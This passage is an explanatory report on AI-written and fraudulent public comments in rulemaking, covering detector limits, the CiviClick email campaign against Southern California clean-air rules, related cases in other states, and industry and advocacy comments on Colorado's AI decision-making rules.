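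An older filing from the same company would be a good check. Embratel's *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2021), which its attorneys filed a year before ChatGPT's release, asked the FCC to add a satellite to the list of foreign satellites allowed to serve the United States. If its standard passages also scored above 50%, Pangram would be reacting to the way satellite lawyers write. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in federal court without a lawyer, makes a similar check by setting its threshold with complaints filed before the public had chatbots and counting only the rise above that level. The Institute had no such baseline.

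If the Institute is broadly right, though, a model probably saved Embratel's lawyers some hours on the second half of the letter. The company already had attorneys, a satellite business and a history of dealing with the FCC.

### Edited text and borrowed ideas

AI-text detectors work best on text that a model wrote from scratch. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 642 published abstracts. When a model wrote a new abstract from the full article, the detector Pangram missed fewer than 3%. When the model only refined the wording of an existing abstract, Pangram missed 36% of the older ones and 20% of the recent ones. GPTZero, another detector, missed more than half of the refined abstracts in both groups.

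A passage edited by a model keeps much of the author's wording and order, so it contains less of the model's style to detect. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that edited text is recognizable mainly by particular words. "Notably", for example, appeared 27 times as often as in human writing, so a lawyer who deletes it removes some of the evidence. Pangram's makers also choose to ignore the lightest help, so a letter in which a model only fixed the grammar can properly be among the Institute's 131 "fully human" ones. Detection is even harder when people try to hide a model's work. After Karr and colleagues ran the rewritten abstracts through software sold for that purpose, both detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them.

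Even a perfect detector of AI prose could not identify who supplied the facts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a document's prose from its ideas, meaning the claims its author chose to make and how they are organised. A person can dictate her own ideas for a model to write up, or put a model's ideas into her own words. In the paper's tests, the detector Pangram labelled 96% of the second kind human, which is correct about the prose but does not indicate where the ideas came from.

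The ideas and facts in a comment are what count in a rulemaking. If a tenant gives a chatbot the dates on which her heating failed over three winters and files the letter it writes, her letter might score 1.0 for AI-written text. If a consultant asks a model for objections to the heating rule and retypes the best ones in his own style, his comment might score 0. The housing agency would still learn something new from her letter and probably little from his comment, since the model would have had only public information.

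Some newer tools do assess who supplied a document's ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified whether a person or a model had supplied the ideas 97% of the time, averaged over the possible combinations of author. The documents were essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and similar writing, not regulatory filings. The method counts claims as ideas, so at best it could show that a person had thought of an argument about satellite spacing. The agency's engineers would have to judge whether the numbers in the argument came from the company's own measurements.

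### The vendor's figure of 30%

Originality.ai, a company that sells AI-text detection, reports a much higher figure in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*. Its software flagged 215 of 707 comments, or 30.4%, as likely AI. The Department of Education collected the comments for a 2025 public hearing, before it drafted rules on student loans and grants.

Originality.ai has an interest in reporting a high number. Its director of marketing and sales wrote the study, recommended at the end that regulators use the company's detector, and gave no error rate for it. The study also left out every comment under 100 words, or 417 of the 1,124 in the docket. If a model wrote none of those short comments, the share for the whole docket would be 19%.

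The company's data do not show that AI text is concentrated in the topics most important for policy, as it warns. It bases the warning on the 84% of flagged comments that mentioned eligibility, compared with 13% that mentioned loan forgiveness, but the study does not report what share of human comments mentioned eligibility. If that share was also 84%, AI use would be no more common in comments on eligibility than in the rest. Flagged comments were also longer, averaging 250 words against 185, so they had more room to mention several topics.

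The 30% figure and the FCC's 9% come from different software, and detectors often disagree, so the two figures don't establish that individuals use AI three times as much as companies. It is quite plausible that individuals use it more, since people writing about their student loans have no lawyers to draft for them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and GPTZero called 108 of them human. The comparison is a guess until someone runs one detector over both kinds of docket, with older comments as a baseline.

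### Do professionals draft comments with AI?

Law firms, trade associations and consultancies write many of the technical submissions that agencies have to answer, so their use of models probably matters more for the influence gap than anyone else's. No one has established how common it is. Neither the Technology Policy Institute nor Originality.ai surveyed the firms behind the comments, and neither reports searching the dockets for disclosures or for the invented citations that careless use of a model produces. Embratel's letter is the best available example, and the evidence that a model was used is a row of scores.

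The indirect evidence is mixed. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions informal analyses that found little sign of AI in companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which, like FCC filings, lawyers review closely. But the Institute used Claude to write its own post, so at least one professional participant in FCC proceedings finds a model good enough to write policy analysis published under its name, though a blog post is not a legal filing. The invented authorities that Etherington reported came mostly from British complaints and disciplinary cases.

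Product pages show more about the public's use of AI than about professionals' use. Federal Regulation Digest's *Comment Helper* offers fill-in-the-blank templates and an "AI Comment Drafter" for people who describe their concern in a few words. A trade association's regulatory lawyers would have little use for these tools. They can use a general-purpose model on their own files, and that use would not appear on any product page.

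If a letter doesn't mention AI, that is also weak evidence that its writer didn't use it. Section 553 does not require commenters to disclose how they wrote their comments, and in the newspaper study very few articles that used AI disclosed it, even though newspapers are accountable to their readers. A law firm has even less reason to disclose AI use to an agency, or to a client paying by the hour.

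AI detectors are unlikely to fill this gap because they are worst at catching the way professionals would use a model. A firm would supply the argument, have the model draft or tidy parts of the filing, and then have a partner rewrite the result, while a first-time commenter is more likely to file what the chatbot produced. Counts based on detectors will therefore tend to find AI use among individuals and miss it among well-resourced filers, even if both use it equally.

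## AI-assisted campaigns against clean-air rules in California

In an August 2025 sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, the Southern California public affairs consultant Matt Klink explained how he had helped defeat two clean-air rules. His campaign had sent regulators more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Public records confirm the emails and the vote. It is much less certain that AI wrote the emails and that they changed the result, as newspapers and environmental groups later reported, or that the people named as senders had agreed to them.

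### An experiment on Idaho's Medicaid waiver

Even before ChatGPT, people worried that software could fill a docket with convincing fake comments. Most of the fake comments in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket reused a limited set of phrases, which helped investigators spot them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model could avoid that repetition. Idaho had asked the federal government for a waiver to change its Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, and the government was taking comments on a public website.

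Weiss further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments about other Medicaid waivers. He wrote a program that submitted 1,001 of the model's comments between October 26 and 30, or 55% of the 1,810 the government received. The wording varied, and many of the comments were relevant. Some discussed how many people would lose coverage, and others described invented personal experiences. After 108 people had practiced on easier examples, Weiss asked them to tell his comments from real ones. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. He published the results in the journal *Technology Science* and withdrew the comments.

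After this experiment, nobody could assume that fake commenters would repeat one another. Weiss did not test whether such comments would influence an agency.

### The proposed fees on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in Los Angeles, Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties, the smoggiest region in the United States. The region's 10 million gas furnaces and water heaters emit almost 7 tons of nitrogen oxides a day, according to CalMatters (2025). The district's staff spent about two years on amendments to Rule 1111 for furnaces and Rule 1121 for water heaters. An early version would have required manufacturers to sell only zero-emission models from 2031.

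The version that reached the board was milder. It set targets for zero-emission models, mostly electric heat pumps, to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027, rising to 90% in 2036. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, manufacturers would have paid $100 per gas furnace and $50 per gas water heater sold within those targets, and $500 per furnace and $250 per water heater sold beyond them. The money would have helped pay for zero-emission appliances, especially in disadvantaged communities. Households could have kept their gas heaters and bought new gas ones.

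The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and 10,000 cases of asthma. It also estimated that replacing a gas water heater with a heat pump would cost a household $2,000 more than buying another gas one, and that replacing only a furnace would cost $8,000 more. Opponents therefore had good reason to complain about cost, even when they wrongly called the rules a ban.

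### More than 20,000 emails

The opponents included the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), landlords, estate agents and chambers of commerce. Klink says in the interview that he needed "real emails from real voters very quickly". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company used its own database to contact more than half a million people in the region, which would mean about one email for every 25 people contacted. There were two rounds of emails because the district amended the proposal halfway through and staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink says the second round produced three times as many emails as the first.

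The South Coast Air Quality Management District's published log of letters shows a batch of 9,331 opposing letters on March 13, 2025, and another of 14,369 on June 3, three days before the vote. It does not name the senders. The second batch is about one and a half times as large as the first, so if Klink's "three times" is right, some of the March letters probably came from another campaign. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a search tool built by supporters of the rules, identifies the Sacramento firm Swing Strategies as another bulk sender.

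The log's other batches add up to roughly 2,700 letters against the rules and 5,900 in favour, many of them also from organised campaigns, so supporters would have outnumbered opponents by about two to one without the two big batches. Once those are included, opponents sent about four-fifths of the letters. In federal rulemaking, by contrast, Judge-Lord found that public interest groups usually organise most of the mass comments.

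Nobody has disclosed who paid for the campaign. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that made the campaign widely known in February 2026, reports that Klink did not answer questions about its cost or funding. Clevinger says only that Klink "raised the money". Klink has his own firm and is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm with more than 100 clients, including Sempra, which owns SoCalGas, and the California Apartment Association. This connection makes it reasonable to ask whether SoCalGas paid, but is not evidence that it did.

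### Five replies from 172 people

The Times relied on public records requests, and district staff confirmed that more than 20,000 of the opposing comments had come through CiviClick. Staff had already found the emails odd. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that several arrived from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Neither proves fraud, because a platform that sends emails for people who click a button could produce both.

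The district then wrote to 172 of the people named as senders and asked whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

An opinion piece in the Star-Telegram reported that "a majority of respondents" had denied submitting the comments, meaning three of the five people who replied. Even if those five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false senders would run from about 15% to 95%. The 167 people who did not reply add more uncertainty. If all of them had really sent their emails, the share of denials among the 172 would be under 2%, and if none had, it would be almost 99%.

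The people who replied are unlikely to be typical. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to answer than someone who clicked a button, so denials may be overrepresented. But invented people can't reply, so the worst cases would be missed. A few people may also have clicked and forgotten. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district chose whom to contact after a review of wording and metadata had made it suspicious. The article doesn't say that the choice was random. A random sample of 172 in which everyone answered would have given the true share to within about eight percentage points.

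The denials still matter, because an honest campaign should produce almost none. Something similar happened in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not written them. Sierra Club asked for a criminal investigation of the South Coast campaign in *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Ben Allen, a Democratic state senator, backed the request in Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun.

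### CiviClick's denial

The Times investigation did not establish how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick did not at first answer the paper's questions. Clevinger later told the Times and Canary Media, the news site that published Takemura's article, that the company had not used AI tools in this campaign. He confirmed that it offers clients AI for personalising messages.

Some of CiviClick's marketing makes its denial harder to believe. Futurism quotes an advertisement for an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" text. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger contrasted CiviClick with platforms that "push standardized form letters" and boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages". But software can vary emails without a language model, by shuffling human-written sentences or letting each sender choose from a list of reasons. Dylan Plummer, who led the Sierra Club's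 response, said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district never concluded that AI had written the emails. CiviClick's records would probably settle the matter, and more reliably than any AI-text detector could.

### Did the emails decide the vote?

The board rejected the rules 7–5 on June 6, 2025, after a five-to-six-hour hearing at which more than 200 people signed up to speak. It then voted 7–4 to send the rules back to a committee for milder options. The older rules remain in effect, according to South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*.

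Klink told Campaigns and Elections that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said "we won by one vote". The margin was actually two votes, 7–5. One opponent switching sides would have produced a tie, so the emails decided the vote only if they won over at least two members who would otherwise have voted yes.

The emails may have influenced the decision. Agency insiders told the Times that they almost certainly did, because most agenda items draw only a handful of comments. Two members who voted no wrote in the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) that the board had not rejected a regulation against its staff's advice in more than 25 years. One of them, Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda, said at the hearing that some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town", as quoted in Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal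 Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025).

Yet the emails probably did not persuade Rodriguez or his co-author, Janet Nguyen, who wrote in the same press release that they had "immediately" known their constituents opposed the rules and had "worked hard to get the message out". To change the outcome, the emails would have had to persuade two of the remaining five members.

Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, seems the most likely. She acknowledged at the hearing that the district's job was to cut nitrogen oxides, but said that "poverty is a health issue, too" and that she wished the rules were "more carrot than stick". V. Manuel Perez, a Riverside County supervisor, cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses in his office's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). Nobody has published comparable explanations from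 the other three.

Members also had other reasons to vote no. The day before the vote, the district received a letter from the federal Justice Department threatening to sue if it adopted the rules. Some members cited the threat as one of their reasons, according to LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan*. Klink described the emails as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The vote also largely followed geography. All six members from Orange County and the inland counties voted no, along with the member for western Los Angeles County cities. Klink said the campaign had concentrated on two of those counties, Riverside and San Bernardino, but it may have done so because opposition there was already strong.

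Members' public statements are imperfect evidence, since politicians seldom admit that their mail changed their minds, and the cost argument they gave was also the campaign's message. The emails probably made members who were already uneasy feel safer opposing the rules, but saying they decided the vote would be a stretch. The two groups that credit the emails most both have an interest in doing so. Klink and CiviClick are selling a service, and supporters of the rules would like to show that the defeat was illegitimate.

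### Why volume counts for more with politicians

Federal agencies do not have to follow the majority of commenters, and the officials who run them are appointed. Most members of the South Coast board are city and county politicians who serve on it because of their elected positions. Klink explained this in the interview and praised CiviClick for grasping it quickly. The mayor of Riverside can learn something about her next election from a Riverside voter's email, even if it contains no argument.

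The members also had little chance to consider the emails as arguments. The log lists the file with the 14,369 letters as 960 kilobytes, or less than 70 bytes a letter. That is enough for a name and a city but not for a letter, so the published file was probably little more than a list. Anyone relying on it would have seen how many letters there were but not what they argued. Members may have received full emails in their own inboxes, but nobody could have read 14,369 of them in three days.

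The *Cardozo* article's distinction between false comments and false votes works for the EPA, but not where officials treat comments as a rough opinion poll. There, a forged email does much the same harm as a forged ballot, and the quality of the email's writing makes little difference.

This also limits what the case can tell us about federal rulemaking, where 20,000 short complaints about cost would need no more of an answer than one.

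### The Bay Area emails

In 2023, the Bay Area Air District, which covers nine counties around San Francisco, adopted stricter rules that require new home water heaters to be zero-emission from 2027 and furnaces from 2029. During 2025, members of its board received emails that appeared to come from residents and asked for more study of the economic effects of the district's rules. Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI, sent the emails. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026), which reprints a Sierra Club press release, reports that the Common Sense Coalition, an industry group backed by the Bay Area Council, ran the campaign. The Council is a business association whose members include Chevron and other oil companies.

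The emails went directly to board members, not into a public docket, so they became public only when the Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of them through a records request. Reporters then contacted people named as senders. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* quotes Anthony Clewis of San Pablo in its headline. He said he did not write the letter sent in his name. The newspaper found at least ten such cases.

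This is stronger evidence than the South Coast district has. At least ten of the 85 emails are disputed, so at least about 12% were sent without consent, unless some people forgot sending theirs. In South Coast, three known denials out of 20,000 emails establish almost no minimum. The ten or so denials still don't prove that all 85 emails were false, but Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, writes as if none came from concerned residents.

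Green also found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not answer when asked what the money was for. The Chronicle had exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the money could have paid for them only after the fact. It may have supported the Council's later lobbying on the district's rules, or something else. Chevron, which has a refinery in the district, was therefore helping to finance the Council while the board was deciding what to do.

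The effect on the rule is also unclear. District staff recommended a one-year delay in spring 2026, and Green reports that regulators had taken note of local opposition. Board members were discussing a delay by February 11, before the disputes over the emails became public, according to SPUR's *Urging No Delay to Rule 9-6 Implementation* (2026), a letter from a coalition supporting the rule. The emails could therefore have helped create the impression of public concern. But the district was already working on a more flexible version of the rule by June 2025.

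The campaign did not win outright. In *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), Evergreen Action, a climate group that supports the rule, praised the board for moving forward on May 13. In July the Bay Area Air District (2026) published draft amendments to help property owners with old electrical panels, cramped utility closets or low incomes. In August the California Apartment Association and its San Francisco counterpart signed a letter asking for broader exemptions, a delay and a study of the economic effects. The district has to consider those requests on their merits, even if it throws out every email that Speak4 sent.

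### Ohio and New Mexico

In Ohio, by contrast, the people named in suspect comments may not exist. Open Road Renewables wanted to build Crossroads Solar, a $98 million, 94-megawatt project in Morrow County, north of Columbus. Doug Herling, one of the company's vice presidents, reviewed the comments filed with the state's power siting board and found at least 34 in which people had apparently given false names or falsely said they lived in the county (WYSU, 2026). Herling had an interest in discrediting opponents, but Canary Media then looked for the names in voter and telephone directories and could confirm only one person, whose email address did not work, according to Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project*.

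The siting board rejected the project on March 19, 2026. Kowalski, in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, reports that the project met every other legal requirement and that the board found it "fails to serve the public interest". According to Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?*, the board's main reason was opposition from every local government in the project area and from their constituents. Ohio regulators defer to local governments on renewable energy, so the project might well have failed even without any false comments.

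The quoted comments, such as one calling solar power "a crime against local property owners", are short enough for one person to type dozens in an afternoon. In a similar dispute earlier in Ohio, a Democratic leader in the state legislature asked for an investigation into letters about oil and gas exploration in state parks that used residents' names (Ohio House, *Leader Russo Calls for Investigation into Stolen Identities*). In August 2026, SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* summarised a report that the state's regulators had done little about the problem.

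New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has gone further than anyone in Ohio or California. He analysed all 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, instead of writing to a sample of senders. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports three patterns:

- About 60% of the comments were the same form letter in favour of the project. They came from some 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each.
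- About 4,700 comments, mostly against the project, came from only 17 addresses.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and several of the officials said they had not authorised them.

The 17 addresses suggest that the opponents cheated but do not prove it, because they could belong to advocacy platforms that forward messages from real supporters. Comments sent from many addresses may also lack consent. Residents had already complained that their names appeared on supportive comments after canvassers for the project approached them. Torrez wrote that his findings did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment or what anyone intended. He asked the state to treat the flagged comments as unverified and to consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify them.

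### Five questions about a suspect comment

These comments raise five separate questions, though news reports call them all "fake" or "AI-generated". Evidence that answers one question may be useless for another.

| Question | What could answer it | What language models change |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender exist? | Voter rolls, address records, a reply from the person | Varied wording hides the repetition that used to expose invented senders |
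| Did the sender consent? | Asking the person, or the platform's record of the click | Almost nothing |
| Who wrote the text? | The platform's drafts and logs | A model can write thousands of different texts at almost no cost |
| Who paid? | Invoices, lobbying disclosures, subpoenas | Very little, since most of the expense is in finding supporters |
| Are the statements true? | Staff who know the subject, and outside records | A model can invent plausible figures and personal histories in bulk |

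The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Clewis exists but says he did not consent. A resident who clicks a button to send CiviClick's text has consented, but she didn't write the message and an unknown client paid for it. The message may still be accurate about the price of a heat pump. Named people also make false statements without help from software. In his interview, Klink wrongly said that one of the two South Coast rules covered air conditioners and that the rules would have forced new buildings to go all-electric. The rules covered furnaces and water heaters.

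Language models therefore matter most to the third and fifth questions, and only indirectly to the first. Weiss's experiment is the clearest example, because it used invented senders and text from a model, and some of the experiences described were false. In the California cases, the serious accusation is that someone used real people's names without permission. Doing that takes a database of names and addresses, and it was common in 2017 without language models. The South Coast campaign would look much the same if CiviClick is telling the truth about AI, and using names without consent would be the worse offence even if it is lying.

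What officials most need to know about a comment depends on their role. A federal engineer who receives a claim about how long a filter lasts needs to know whether it is true, and the sender's identity is mostly a clue to that. A mayor who receives 14,369 names needs to know whether they belong to real residents who meant to write, and checking the prose for signs of AI would not answer either question.

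Easily generated text therefore does little to help an honest group with no money impress a board like South Coast's. A model could write 20,000 different emails for a tenants' group in a day, but the group would still have to find 20,000 people willing to sign them or invent the signers. Klink had a budget, a firm that guaranteed results and a list of half a million people to contact. The log lists 1,560 letters from members and the local chapter of the Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental organisations in the country.

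## Who comments on rules about AI in Colorado, California and Washington

In 2026 Colorado's attorney general began writing rules for public chatbots and for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Trade groups for the companies that build such software sent comments, so some commenters represent businesses whose products others can use to draft their own comments. The attorney general's office published more than one draft, so readers can compare them to see whether requested changes were added or removed.

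### What the Colorado laws require

Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. The law firm Davis Polk calls the new act decidedly narrower and notes that it omits many of the old law's most controversial parts, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. The attorney general can only write rules on what the statute still contains, so the legislature settled these questions before anyone could comment on a rule.

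The remaining duties fall on "developers", who make a system, and "deployers", who use it. The act covers a system if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about employment, housing, credit, insurance or education. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. That person can then ask for the personal data used, correct errors in it, and request a human review, as far as one is commercially reasonable.

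The second law, the Chatbot Safety Act, requires companies that run public chatbots to estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to a machine, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Companies must also report to the attorney general every year. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Three rounds of comments

Colorado follows its own administrative procedure act, not section 553, but the steps are similar. According to the Colorado Attorney General's web page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office first published a list of questions and took informal answers until July 13. It proposed rules on August 11 and accepted comments until a public hearing on October 26, but only comments received by September 4 could influence the revised interim draft. That draft is dated October 6, about two weeks later than planned, which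 left commenters 20 days to respond.

Anyone who wanted the state to analyse the rules' costs and benefits had to ask within five days of their publication in the state register. A deadline that short helps only people who were already watching for the rules.

Business groups took part from the start. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) and wrote again in September and October. SIFMA, which represents more than 350 securities firms, banks and asset managers, wrote in July and September. Consumer lenders and two technology trade groups, CCIA and NetChoice, also sent letters. At the October hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general to reconsider parts of the rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

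On the other side, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) is a July letter that the privacy group (EPIC) signed with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns against the commercial exploitation of children. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had filed its own letter that month, and EPIC endorsed the ACLU's list of decisions that the rules should cover instead of writing a full list itself. EPIC and its partners commented again on October 26, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified. The non-profit Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) asked the state to bring the new act into line with its existing privacy law.

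This list covers filers who published their letters or whose letters others cited, so it probably under-represents individuals, small firms and local unions. None of the organisations is a newcomer. EPIC and its partners helped write a model chatbot bill that seven states considered in 2026, and EPIC had commented on Colorado's privacy rules three years earlier.

### When a score counts

The most important request concerned the phrase "materially influence". Under the act, software materially influences a decision if its output affects the outcome and is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning one that is not too small to matter. CCIA (2026) thought this far too broad and asked for a tighter threshold, pointing to California, where the technology must "replace or substantially replace" a human decision-maker. EPIC supported the existing definition and wanted the rules to state that the law still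 covers a decision that a human merely rubber-stamps.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, reported that many early comments had asked for clarification. It offered two definitions, which differ when, for example, a landlord's software gives an applicant a risk score and a manager looks at the score, reads the applicant's references and turns her down.

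Under Standard 1, the score counts even if the references mattered more, unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, the score might not count if the references played a "significantly larger role", and the applicant would then have no right under the act to learn that a score existed.

Both versions presume that the score mattered if it was about her, the manager saw it, and the decision agreed with it. Under Standard 1, the landlord might rebut this by showing that the manager wrote down a judgement before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, he can rebut it by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision, provided the manager had the authority and knowledge to decide alone.

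Lenders and securities firms preferred Standard 2. AFSA (2026), the consumer lenders' association, argued that Standard 1 would make nearly every model output in a credit decision material, even where other factors had decided the matter. The October draft adopted Standard 2, which Crenshaw (2026) welcomed on behalf of the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He wrote that the draft also lets a business rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applies hard cut-offs, such as a minimum grade. In August, that defence had appeared only under Standard 1, the stricter definition, so businesses obtained both the defence and the looser definition.

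Crenshaw still wants the state to remove part of the presumption. He argues that it confuses correlation with causation, since it also catches a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software. This is true, but a presumption just determines who has to produce the evidence. Only the landlord has the file, so it makes sense to ask him for it. The objection would also be stronger if the presumption were hard to rebut, and the October draft apparently made rebutting it easier.

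### Other requests from both sides

In its September letter, *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), SIFMA thanked the state for including "several" of its July recommendations, though the published summary doesn't list which ones. The Chamber likewise found "constructive revisions" in the October draft. These acknowledgements are credible because lobbyists usually have reason to complain that a rule is still too strict, although associations also like to show their members that their letters work.

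The known results are mixed.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a score as minor if other factors played a much larger role | SIFMA, AFSA | Adopted in October |
| Allow more time after January 1, 2027 | Business groups | Date kept, with a promise of restraint in enforcement |
| Let businesses give categories of data sources instead of names | Chamber | October draft still required names |
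| Require specific reasons in plain language | EPIC and partners | Included in August |
| Show people the specific data used about them | EPIC and partners | Included in August and kept in October |
| Judge an "adverse outcome" from the consumer's side | EPIC and partners | Term left undefined in August |
| Read "consequential decision" more broadly | EPIC and partners | August draft kept the statute's definition |

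EPIC had argued that a vague notice is as useless to a consumer as no notice. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) came close to that position. It would require a business to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, rather than just tell her that she failed to meet its internal standards. If one reason was a risk score, the business would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. The draft gives the example of a tenant whose deposit doubled because software rated her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

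The draft also required businesses to name every source of the data, including the original source behind a data broker. Crenshaw objects that the statute calls only for the "types, categories, and sources" of the data, and that listing categories would be pointless if a business had to name every source. This reading seems weak, because "types" and "categories" describe the data, such as a credit score, while "sources" describes where it came from, and someone could reasonably want both. His practical objection, that a company may not know where its vendor's supplier got the information, is better. He asks that, at a minimum, the rule be narrowed so that businesses have to identify only whoever gave them the data directly.

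The October draft gave each side something on scores. It still treats a person's score as personal data that she can ask to see, but it confirms that her right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. The August provision on corrections did not contain that limit. She could have a wrong eviction record corrected and ask for a new decision, but she could not demand a better score just because she thinks hers is unfair.

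Business groups did not get more time. The state offered a cover letter in which the attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw points out that such a statement isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or some other grace period. He also complains that the state had published no figures on the cost of compliance.

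EPIC and its partners probably did worse than industry, even though a count of the table's rows suggests they did about as well. The definition of "materially influence" matters more than the other rows because it decides whether a system is covered at all. The specific reasons and named sources don't help an applicant if the landlord can show that the score was a minor factor. At the hearing, EPIC's lawyer said that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

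None of this proves that a letter caused a change. The state said it based its two definitions on the wording of the act, how Colorado law interprets "de minimis", and the comments it had received. It might have reached Standard 2 without the lenders and required specific reasons without EPIC. The act required rules on disclosure, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) lists making notices clear and accessible among its aims.

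### Similar requests with opposite aims

Both sides asked for rules that fit with existing law, but they meant different things. SIFMA wanted the notices that lenders already send under federal credit laws to satisfy Colorado's requirements. It also asked for model notices and legal protection for firms that use them. Under the August draft, a lender that sends the federal notice need not repeat its reasons, but must add information about the software and the person's new rights. EPIC wanted the rules to remind businesses that other laws still apply.

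Businesses also disagree about who should carry the duties. A bank that buys a scoring system doesn't want to become its legal "developer" by adjusting the settings, and SIFMA asked the state to confirm that ordinary configuration would not have that effect. The system's maker would rather not be responsible for how the bank uses it. The state asked commenters whether vendors should have to help their customers answer consumers' requests, so a trade group that represents both vendors and their customers has to find a position that suits both.

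### What individuals could add

At least one individual filed a technical submission. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* presents a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, filed two days before the deadline. Thornhill asked for reasons tied to the particular decision and for records of what human reviewers considered. The August draft required a record of the evidence "available to the reviewer", but a reviewer can have a tenant's letter in the file without opening it. An agency could fix this by changing a few words, and suggesting the change takes careful reading but no private data.

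Most people affected by these systems would find it harder to contribute, even with a model's help. A truck driver knows how long he waits at a loading dock, but a woman who is turned down for an apartment usually can't tell whether software was involved. EPIC complains that consumers have to prove that a system was used on them at all. The people with the most relevant experience therefore can't describe it to the state until the rules are in force, while the landlord and the vendor have records of every score.

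Language models could help more with reading draft rules. Between August and October, the state moved its rules on human review from Rule 7 to Rule 8 and its rules on naming data sources from Rule 6 to Rule 7. Someone who had prepared a comment on the first draft had 20 days to work out what had changed. The Chamber has staff to do this. For a tenants' group, a chatbot given both drafts could do much of the comparison in minutes, though someone would still have to check it.

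### California's narrower test

California's privacy agency issued the state's rules on automated decisions, which also begin to apply on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*.

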